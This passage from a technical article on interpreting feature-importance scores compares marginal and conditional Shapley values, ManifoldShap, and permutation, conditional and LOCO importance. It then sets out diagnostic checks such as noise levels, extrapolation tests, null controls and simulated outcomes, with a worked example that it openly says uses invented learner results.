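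Taufiq and colleagues' own compromise, ManifoldShap, keeps the causal argument but restricts where it applies. An analyst draws the missing features as in marginal sampling, discards every combination outside a chosen region $\mathcal Z$, and averages the rest:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in \mathcal Z\big].$$

The region could be wherever the estimated density exceeds a threshold, or the smallest region that holds 99.9% of the data. A larger region brings the values closer to marginal ones but makes them more sensitive to how the model extrapolates.

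One experiment compared four methods on the function $x_1$, using two Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.85, and counted how often each method gave the irrelevant $x_2$ the larger score across 500 rows. Marginal sampling never did, ManifoldShap did in 4% of rows, the density-weighted method in about 20%, and conditional sampling in more than 30%. A second function was identical inside the region to which ManifoldShap restricts evaluation, but also depended on $x_2$ outside it. With this function, the share rose to more than 50% for marginal sampling and about 10% for ManifoldShap. Whether the 50% is an error depends on the question being asked, because the second function does use $x_2$ outside the region.

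ManifoldShap loses the guarantee that an unused feature scores zero. With exact copies, discarding leaves only combinations with $x_1 = x_2$, so its values equal the conditional ones and $x_2$ gets half the credit. It is therefore least of a compromise where the two sides disagree most. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that the causal reading weakens when the data fill only a thin part of the space.

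Researchers have not settled on one convention. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) states that the most common software packages use marginal values, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional values as standard. Conditional values are becoming more practical. The second paper estimates them with pretrained models for tables, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) adds confidence intervals, which existing packages lacked. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions and ask researchers to report the ones they used, including the value function.

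### Auditing a deployed model

The purpose of an audit is to find out what one function does, so the causal argument applies directly. Chen and colleagues tested this with a logistic regression that predicts loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, then set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. The conditional ranking sometimes led applicants to change features that the model barely used.

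The test favours marginal values because, for a linear model, they equal the change from setting a feature to its mean. It is still a fair test of the advice a rejected applicant wants, as long as the applicant can change one feature without affecting the others.

Marginal values may also be easier to understand. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts compared several kinds of Shapley value and gave the highest clarity rating to the one that draws each missing feature separately. This version creates even more unrealistic rows than ordinary marginal sampling, which draws the missing features together from one real row, so the clarity of an explanation is not evidence that it is reliable.

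An audit for discrimination can need the conditional version. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality in a health survey of 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. Body mass index had a marginal value of zero but a nonzero conditional value, because the model used waist circumference and other related features. A bank's model could depend on a protected characteristic in the same way without receiving it as an input. The auditor then needs data on that characteristic, and a simpler check of which inputs correlate with it may be enough.

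Any audit has to test the deployed model itself, since a refit with another seed can behave differently away from the data. The auditor also needs to know which inputs the model will receive. The model's response to unusual combinations matters if typing errors, new kinds of customers or a change in the population can produce them, unless the software rejects such inputs. Even when the response matters, a marginal score weights these combinations by how often random mixing produces them, which has little to do with how often the model will receive them. A list of plausible unusual inputs with the model's prediction for each would be more informative.

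### Learning about a process

For a scientist, conditional Shapley values have an advantage in theory. Frye and colleagues show that as a model approaches the best possible predictor, these values come closer to describing how well each set of features predicts the outcome. They checked this with a forest that predicted LSD use from ten yes/no questions about other drugs. They trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 possible sets of questions and computed Shapley values from the forests' accuracies. The results matched the original forest's conditional values but not its marginal values.

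Chen and colleagues tested the same idea on gene data from leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise, and fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. The lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values found more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values, because conditional values also assigned importance to the dropped genes.

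The elastic net, a linear regression that spreads weight over correlated features, did about as well with marginal values as the lasso did with conditional ones. It took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation for the lasso took six hours. The marginal ranking improved only because the learner changed, so this solution requires a learner whose way of weighting features suits the problem.

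Being true to the data still doesn't reveal causes. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Glucose follows

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + \text{noise},$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 for diabetes and 0 otherwise, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, and 15% of patients have diabetes. For a patient with a glucose level of 129, the probability of diabetes is 81% if $C$ is 40, 15% if it is 60, and 0.7% if it is 80. A large breakfast explains the high glucose, so diabetes becomes less likely.

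Carbohydrates therefore get Shapley values that fall as intake rises. These values correctly describe the prediction, and a doctor should take breakfast into account, but they don't show that a big breakfast protects against diabetes. Marginal sampling would not prevent this misreading, because the best predictor itself uses carbohydrates this way.

Martin and Haufe's alternative intervenes on the other features instead of observing them. Artificially setting a patient's glucose to 129 would break its connection to diabetes, so breakfast would no longer carry any information about diabetes and would score zero. But the method needs a diagram of what causes what, and it assumes that the diagram omits no common causes. A scientist needs representative data and an accurate model to learn what predicts an outcome, and also needs causal knowledge from outside the dataset to learn what causes it.

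### Predicting the effect of an intervention

Some decisions create combinations that the data lack. Suppose a landlord wants to know the yearly heating cost of a five-room flat after removing four of its five radiators. This requires a prediction away from the data, so a method that avoids such points can't provide it. But marginal sampling doesn't make the prediction correct. For the altered flat, the two equally accurate heating models from earlier, 4 × rooms + 2 × radiators and 6 × rooms, predict yearly costs of 2,200 and 3,000 euros.

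Janzing and colleagues' argument concerns interventions on a program's inputs, not on flats, so it doesn't settle which is right. An auditor can report 2,200 euros as a fact about the first model, but the landlord needs to know what the heating will cost.

Real interventions can also change more than one feature. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) criticises explanations that ignore this and divides a feature's effect on the prediction into a direct part and an indirect part that works through other features. In the first heating model, an extra room directly raises the predicted cost by 400 euros. If builders always install a radiator in a new room, the total effect is 600 euros. Calculating this total requires knowing that rooms lead to radiators, not the reverse. The result is still an effect on the model's prediction, not on the actual bill.

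The landlord therefore needs either measured costs from flats with the new combination or a good reason to trust the model's form there, such as knowing that rooms and radiators contribute to the cost separately. Measuring is often better. The two models' predictions for the altered flat differ by 800 euros, about nine times their typical error, so measuring a few such flats could show which model is closer.

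## How to tell whether a score reflects the data or the learner

The landlord can settle the question by measuring a few unusual flats. An analyst with a table of importance scores usually can't collect new data, but can run checks on the data and models they already have. The order of the checks matters because a failure in an early one makes the later results hard to interpret.

Before running any checks, the analyst should write down what the score is for. Molnar and colleagues note that people often don't. Ewald and colleagues cite a study in which practitioners mostly chose an explanation method by its publication year or by whether its output matched their intuition. If the question is about one deployed model, it doesn't matter whether another learner gives a different score. The checks below are for analysts who want to claim that a feature matters for the outcome itself.

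### Accuracy and the noise level

The first check is to compare the model's held-out loss with the noise variance, the lowest squared loss any model can reach. The gap is the excess risk. A LOCO score smaller than this gap could be entirely due to learner error.

Molnar and colleagues point out that the noise level is usually unknown, so nobody can be certain that a model fits as well as possible. Repeated measurements under the same conditions give a direct estimate of the noise, and outcomes of nearly identical rows give a rougher one. When neither is available, the best held-out loss among several well-tuned learners still gives an upper limit on the noise.

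Computed outcomes can be free of noise. *Near-axis quasi-isodynamic database* (Rodríguez and Plunk, 2026) presents more than 800,000 computed designs for stellarators, fusion devices that confine plasma with twisted magnetic fields. One of the paper's models predicts a property of the field from eight design settings with an $R^2$ of 0.97. The settings determine the property exactly, so the 3% of variance the model doesn't explain is all excess risk.

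A model can have a good overall score and still fail for one group. In *Machine Learning to Predict Spectral Anisotropy in Valence-to-Core X-ray Emission Spectroscopy*, Cardot, Tichenor and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest on about 11,500 crystal structures to predict how strongly an X-ray spectrum depends on direction. The test $R^2$ was 0.79 overall and 0.85 for copper compounds, but only 0.01 for scandium compounds, so we can learn almost nothing about scandium compounds from this forest's importance scores.

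A model must be accurate for its scores to reflect the data, but accuracy is not enough. In a simulation by Ewald and colleagues, $x_2$ was a near-perfect copy of $x_1$, and neither affected the outcome. A linear model with pairwise products had a test error of 0.0103, barely above the noise variance of 0.01. Yet it contained the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, which is close to zero on real rows. By the formula for linear functions, this term alone gives each of the two features a permutation importance of about 0.26, which is 25 times the model's test error.

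### How many shuffled rows leave the data

The simplest test is to count the shuffled rows that break a rule known from the subject, such as rows in which a person graduates before they are born. Few datasets allow an exact count of impossible rows, but Rodríguez and Plunk's does. They tried a regular grid of settings and discarded every combination that gave no valid magnetic field, so they could look up whether a shuffled row lands on a discarded combination.

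A more general test uses nearest-neighbour distances. The analyst measures the distance from each held-out real row to its nearest training row, finds the distance that 99% of these rows stay within, and counts the shuffled rows whose nearest training row is farther away than that. In the earlier example with 200 rows on the diagonal of the unit square, a new real row usually has a training row within 0.01. After a shuffle, 74% of the rows are more than 0.1 from the diagonal, and so from every training row.

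This test requires features on comparable scales, and it weakens as features are added. With fifty features, even real rows are far from their neighbours, so one impossible value barely changes the distance. With many features, it helps to measure distance using only the shuffled feature and the few features that predict it best.

The analyst can also train a classifier to tell real rows from shuffled ones, using equal numbers of each, and test it on unseen rows. If both kinds of row have the same distribution, its accuracy will be about 50%. For two Gaussian features, the best possible classifier would be right 59% of the time at a correlation of 0.5, 76% at 0.9 and 90% at 0.99. Accuracy near 50% can also mean the classifier is too weak to find the difference.

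The classifier's probabilities for individual rows are more useful than its accuracy. If they are well calibrated, a row with a 99% probability of being shuffled lies in a region that is about a hundred times as common after the shuffle as before. The analyst can then work out how much of the permutation score comes from such rows. If they make up 10% of the rows but supply 80% of the score, the score mostly describes the model's behaviour where there is hardly any data.

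Distances and classifiers don't involve the fitted model, so they can't show that its predictions are wrong. For example, a linear regression may predict correctly far from the data if the true function is linear.

The analyst can also compare the densities of the model's predictions for real rows, shuffled rows, and rows with conditional replacement values. Borgonovo and colleagues used this comparison to find the heavy tail that shuffling the large-lot share produced in their Boston regression. Predictions far beyond any plausible outcome are strong evidence of bad extrapolation.

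A normal-looking density doesn't rule out model error, though. A forest's predictions always stay within the range of its training outcomes, and some errors make the density narrower. When the training data lie on the diagonal, for example, Nadaraya-Watson regression predicts the midpoint of the two shuffled values, and the midpoint of two independent uniform values has half the variance of either one.

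### Changing the seed, the sample and the learner

The analyst next refits the model many times, changing first only the seed, then the training sample, then the learner, and records each feature's score and rank. Variation between seeds comes from optimisation error, and variation between samples comes mostly from estimation error. If the scores still differ between learners after averaging over seeds and samples, the cause is systematic, such as approximation error or different behaviour away from the data.

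Fitting the linear model to a new sample would have exposed the false scores in the simulation by Ewald and colleagues. Even with 7,000 training rows, the standard error of the coefficient 0.36 is about 1.2 because the two features hardly differ, so another sample could easily have given −1 or 2. Changing the learner would also have helped, since they report the problem for the linear model but not for their random forest.

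Agreement between learners' feature rankings needs to be compared with a baseline. In the electrospinning comparison, one undisputed top feature accounted for all the agreement, so it is better to leave such a feature out before calculating a rank correlation. A handful of learners also can't cover every model that predicts well. Model class reliance attempts to cover them all within a chosen class.

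A narrow spread of scores across seeds shows only that the score is repeatable. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* warns that its plots of scores over different seeds are not confidence intervals. If a learner makes the same mistake in every run, its scores will have a narrow spread around a wrong value.

### Comparing the three scores

For the best possible predictor under squared loss, conditional importance is exactly twice LOCO importance. If the estimates don't have this ratio, at least one of them is wrong. The cause could be excess risk in either prediction model, a poor sampler, or too few test rows. *A Principled Approach* compared several estimators of this quantity on the bicycle data, using boosted trees, a forest, a neural network and a support vector machine. For each learner, the estimators gave broadly similar values and rankings.

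Permutation importance should usually be higher than conditional importance when features are correlated. For a linear function, the expected ratio is

$$\frac{\mathrm{PI}_j}{\mathrm{CI}_j} = \frac{1}{1 - R_j^2},$$

where $R_j^2$ is the share of feature $j$'s variance that the other features explain. With two features, the ratio is 1.3 at a correlation of 0.5, 5.3 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.99. An observed ratio close to the expected one suggests ordinary redundancy, while a much larger one suggests extrapolation. For nonlinear functions the formula is only a rough guide.

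In the Boston regression, the ratio for the large-lot share was about 300. For highway access in the neural network, it was about four. Redundancy could explain that ratio if the other features predict 75% of the variance in highway access. Borgonovo and colleagues judged the overall effect of extrapolation on the network to be low, even though the permutation score was much higher than the restricted one.

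### Scoring correlated features as a group

When several features carry similar information, the analyst can remove them together and refit the model. Ewald and colleagues call this leave-one-group-out importance. A high group score with low individual scores means the features can replace each other.

In the X-ray study, the two top features both describe how unevenly the neighbouring atoms surround a metal atom, and their formulas differ only in whether they weight the neighbours by charge. Cardot and colleagues scored them separately, so the scores partly reflect how the forest happened to divide its splits between them. A joint score would show how much the forest relies on information about this unevenness.

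Rodríguez and Plunk warn that a model often relies more on one of two similar features, which makes the other look unimportant under permutation. They therefore also report conditional SAGE values, which give features credit for the information they share.

Analysts should use correlations or subject knowledge to choose the groups before looking at the scores, because otherwise they can pick groups that support a conclusion they prefer.

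### Controls with known answers

A *negative control* is a feature that cannot help predict the outcome, such as a column of random noise, added to see what score it gets. Cardot and colleagues divided each feature's permutation score by that of a noise feature, and took a ratio of five to mean that the feature was five times as informative as noise. These ratios are unreliable because the noise feature's true score is zero, so its measured score is mostly chance. If the measured score had been half as large, every ratio would have doubled.

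A safer test is to add perhaps twenty noise columns and check whether a real feature scores higher than all of them. Shuffled copies of the real columns work well, since they have the same outliers and the same number of categories. This control reveals scores that could come from overfitting or chance. But it can't detect extrapolation, because a noise column is unrelated to the other features, so shuffling it again creates no unusual rows.

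To detect it, the analyst needs a null feature that is correlated with the real ones:

$$z = 0.9\,s + \sqrt{0.19}\,e.$$

Here $s$ is a weighted sum of real features, scaled to variance 1, and $e$ is fresh random noise with variance 1. The new feature $z$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $s$ but adds no information about the outcome, so its permutation, conditional and LOCO importance should all be zero. A clearly positive permutation score means the model uses $z$ as a stand-in for real features. A score of zero is reassuring only for features with a similar correlation, and it doesn't show whether relevant features score too high.

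The most informative control keeps the real features, with all their gaps and correlations, and replaces the outcome with a simulated one. The analyst picks a function of the features and adds about as much noise as was estimated for the real outcome. The analyst then refits the learner on the simulated outcome and compares its importance scores with the true ones, which can be computed from the chosen function.

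The analyst knows the function everywhere, including at impossible combinations of feature values, and can calculate its true permutation importance to any precision. The true conditional and LOCO values are zero for unused features, but for the others they depend on the features' conditional distribution, which the analyst still has to estimate. A forest will probably do well on an outcome that another forest generated, so it is worth generating outcomes from both an additive function and one with interactions.

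### A null feature in the bicycle data

In *A Principled Approach*, permutation, conditional and LOCO importance all gave the year a score near zero in the bicycle data, whichever of the four learners the researchers used. They acknowledged that the year might still matter and that every method might have missed it. So they added an artificial null feature that had a correlation of 0.9 with a linear combination of the original features, and repeated the analysis at least 50 times with different seeds.

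Permutation importance gave the artificial feature a score of zero because the fitted models did not use it. LOCO scores varied widely and were often nonzero, although the true value is zero. For a null feature, the LOCO score is the difference between the excess risks of the models fitted with and without it, plus sampling noise, and both vary from run to run.

The researchers also computed permutation importance for twelve regression learners, a combination of all twelve, and the pretrained model TabICL, using simulated data with correlations of up to 0.9. Null features generally scored close to zero, but their scores were small and positive for neural networks and nearest-neighbour models in some strongly correlated settings. For nearest-neighbour models, the likely reason is that every column counts towards the distance.

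These results don't necessarily contradict the inflated scores in other studies. The researchers present the bicycle result as evidence against Ewald and colleagues' claim that permutation importance *can* be high for features with no link to the outcome, but one zero score doesn't refute that claim. Both teams would agree that the best possible predictor ignores a null feature, but they differ over whether a fitted model will.

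A short calculation shows when it will. If $z$ adds no information about the outcome, the risk of any model splits into two parts:

$$R(f) = R(\bar f) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(X) \mid X_{-z})\big],$$

where $\bar f$ is the model's prediction averaged over $z$ given the other features. The second part is the price of using $z$. For a linear model with coefficient $\beta$ on $z$, it is $\beta^2$ times the variance of $z$ that the other features can't explain.

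At a correlation of 0.9, if a linear model depends on a null feature enough to give it a permutation score of 0.10, the model's error on real rows rises by about 0.01, which is often enough for training to remove the dependence. In the simulation with near copies, the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$ gives each feature a score of 0.26 but raises the error on real rows by only about 0.0000001, so the training data contain almost no evidence against it. The researchers correctly call this a failure to estimate the linear model, but an analyst who shuffles $x_1$ still gets the wrong impression of the data.

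In the ten-feature benchmark by Hooker and colleagues, the correlated features both affect the outcome. A model has to use them, so a null control doesn't test for this kind of inflation. Their two-feature forest did rely on a null feature at a correlation of 0.9, but it had only 200 rows, and its only other feature was the one that mattered. In the bicycle data, the models had a dozen real features to use, and the null feature resembled a mixture of them instead of the most important one. This probably made the models less likely to rely on it.

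### A worked diagnosis

Suppose again that $y = x_1 + \text{noise}$, where the noise has variance 0.2 and the two features each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The first row of the table gives the correct values. The results for the three learners are invented but consistent with the formulas above. The last column gives the score from shuffling the two features as a pair.

| Model | Held-out error | Permutation, $x_1$ | Permutation, $x_2$ | Conditional, $x_1$ | Conditional, $x_2$ | LOCO, $x_1$ | LOCO, $x_2$ | Pair |
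|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Forest | 0.24 | 1.02 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.94 |
| Network, average over 20 seeds | 0.21 | 2.07 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Kernel regression | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.14 | −0.05 | 1.90 |

In practice, an analyst would not have the first row. The checks on the shuffled rows give the same result for every learner, with about half of the rows more than two conditional standard deviations from where they would be expected. The permutation scores therefore depend heavily on what each learner predicts away from the data.

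If the forest's scores barely change with the seed or the sample, its permutation score of 0.16 for $x_2$ is a stable property of the learner. But the conditional and LOCO scores show that $x_2$ adds next to nothing. The forest uses $x_2$ as a stand-in for $x_1$, and a null control with the same correlation would probably get a similar score. The conditional score for $x_1$ is well below twice the LOCO score, so some error remains in at least one of them.

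Suppose we train the network with 20 different seeds, and its permutation score for $x_1$ has a standard deviation of 0.8 between them. The average score is nearly right, but a single network could give 1.3 or 2.9. Averaging the scores doesn't bring the $x_2$ score to zero, because permuting $x_2$ raises the loss whether a network's weight on it is positive or negative. Averaging the 20 networks' predictions lets these weights largely cancel, which lowers the $x_2$ score from 0.07 to about 0.004.

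**Kernel regression** fails the first check, since the network's error shows that at least 0.06 of the kernel model's error is avoidable. The model has no random seed, so the near tie between the features looks stable. But the negative LOCO score for $x_2$ shows that the model predicts better without it. The kernel treats distances in both features alike, so it effectively averages them. The analyst should give each feature its own bandwidth, or drop $x_2$, and then start again.

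The pair matters in all three models, and its score varies by only 5% between them, but how the credit is divided between $x_1$ and $x_2$ depends on the learner. The analyst could conclude from the two more accurate learners that $x_1$ reduces the error by about 0.2 beyond what $x_2$ provides, and that $x_2$ adds nothing measurable. The analyst should not report any of the separate permutation scores as a fact about the data.

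### When learners agree because they share a bias

If the analyst had tried three kernel methods with equal bandwidths, all three might have scored $x_1$ and $x_2$ nearly equally. Ordinary, ridge and lasso regression would all give $x$ a score of zero when the outcome is a symmetric parabola in $x$. Random forests and boosted trees both predict from averages within leaves, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that a score reflects the data than agreement between a forest and a neural network.

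Very different learners can all be misled by the same data. If $x_1$ drives the outcome but is measured with a noisy instrument, while a related feature $x_2$ is measured precisely, every good learner may rank $x_2$ first. Adding more learners would only make the wrong conclusion, that $x_1$ matters less than $x_2$, look more certain.

The year in the bicycle data may be a milder example. The version that Ewald and colleagues used also has a column for the number of days since the start of 2011, which determines the year. If the models in *A Principled Approach* had this column, they lost no information when the year was missing. The zero scores would then correctly show that the year adds nothing to the other columns, but not that rentals stayed level from one year to the next.

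A simulated outcome is the best test for bias that comes from the learners. The analyst builds in effects that all the learners might miss, such as a symmetric curve or an interaction, and checks whether the scores recover them. The test can't reveal noisy instruments or missing features, because the simulation starts from the recorded values.

### From pattern to reading

These readings apply to claims about the data. Several patterns can occur together, and the accuracy check takes priority over the rest.

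| Pattern | Likely reading | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out error is well above the noise level or another learner's error | The model has missed part of the relationship | Improve the model before interpreting its scores |
| Scores change with the seed | Optimisation error | Score an ensemble |
| Scores change with the sample | Too little data to separate the features | Report the range of scores and ranks, or score a group |
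| Scores are stable within each learner but differ between learners | Systematic differences between the learners | Compare conditional and LOCO scores, and test on a simulated outcome |
| Permutation score is high, conditional and LOCO scores are near zero | The model relies on the feature, but other features can replace it | Score the group, and compare the ratio with the expected one |
| Predictions on shuffled rows are far outside the plausible range | Bad extrapolation | Discard the permutation score |
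| LOCO score is clearly negative | The learner predicts better without the feature | Retune the learner or drop the feature |
| Individual scores are low but the group's score is high | The features share information | Report the group's score |
| A correlated null feature scores as high as a real one | The real feature's score may come from correlation alone | Don't claim that the real feature matters |
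| Conditional score is about twice the LOCO score for accurate learners of different kinds | The scores probably reflect what the feature adds in the data | Confirm with a simulated outcome |
| All learners agree, but they are of similar kinds | Either a real pattern or a shared bias | Add a different kind of learner and a simulated outcome |
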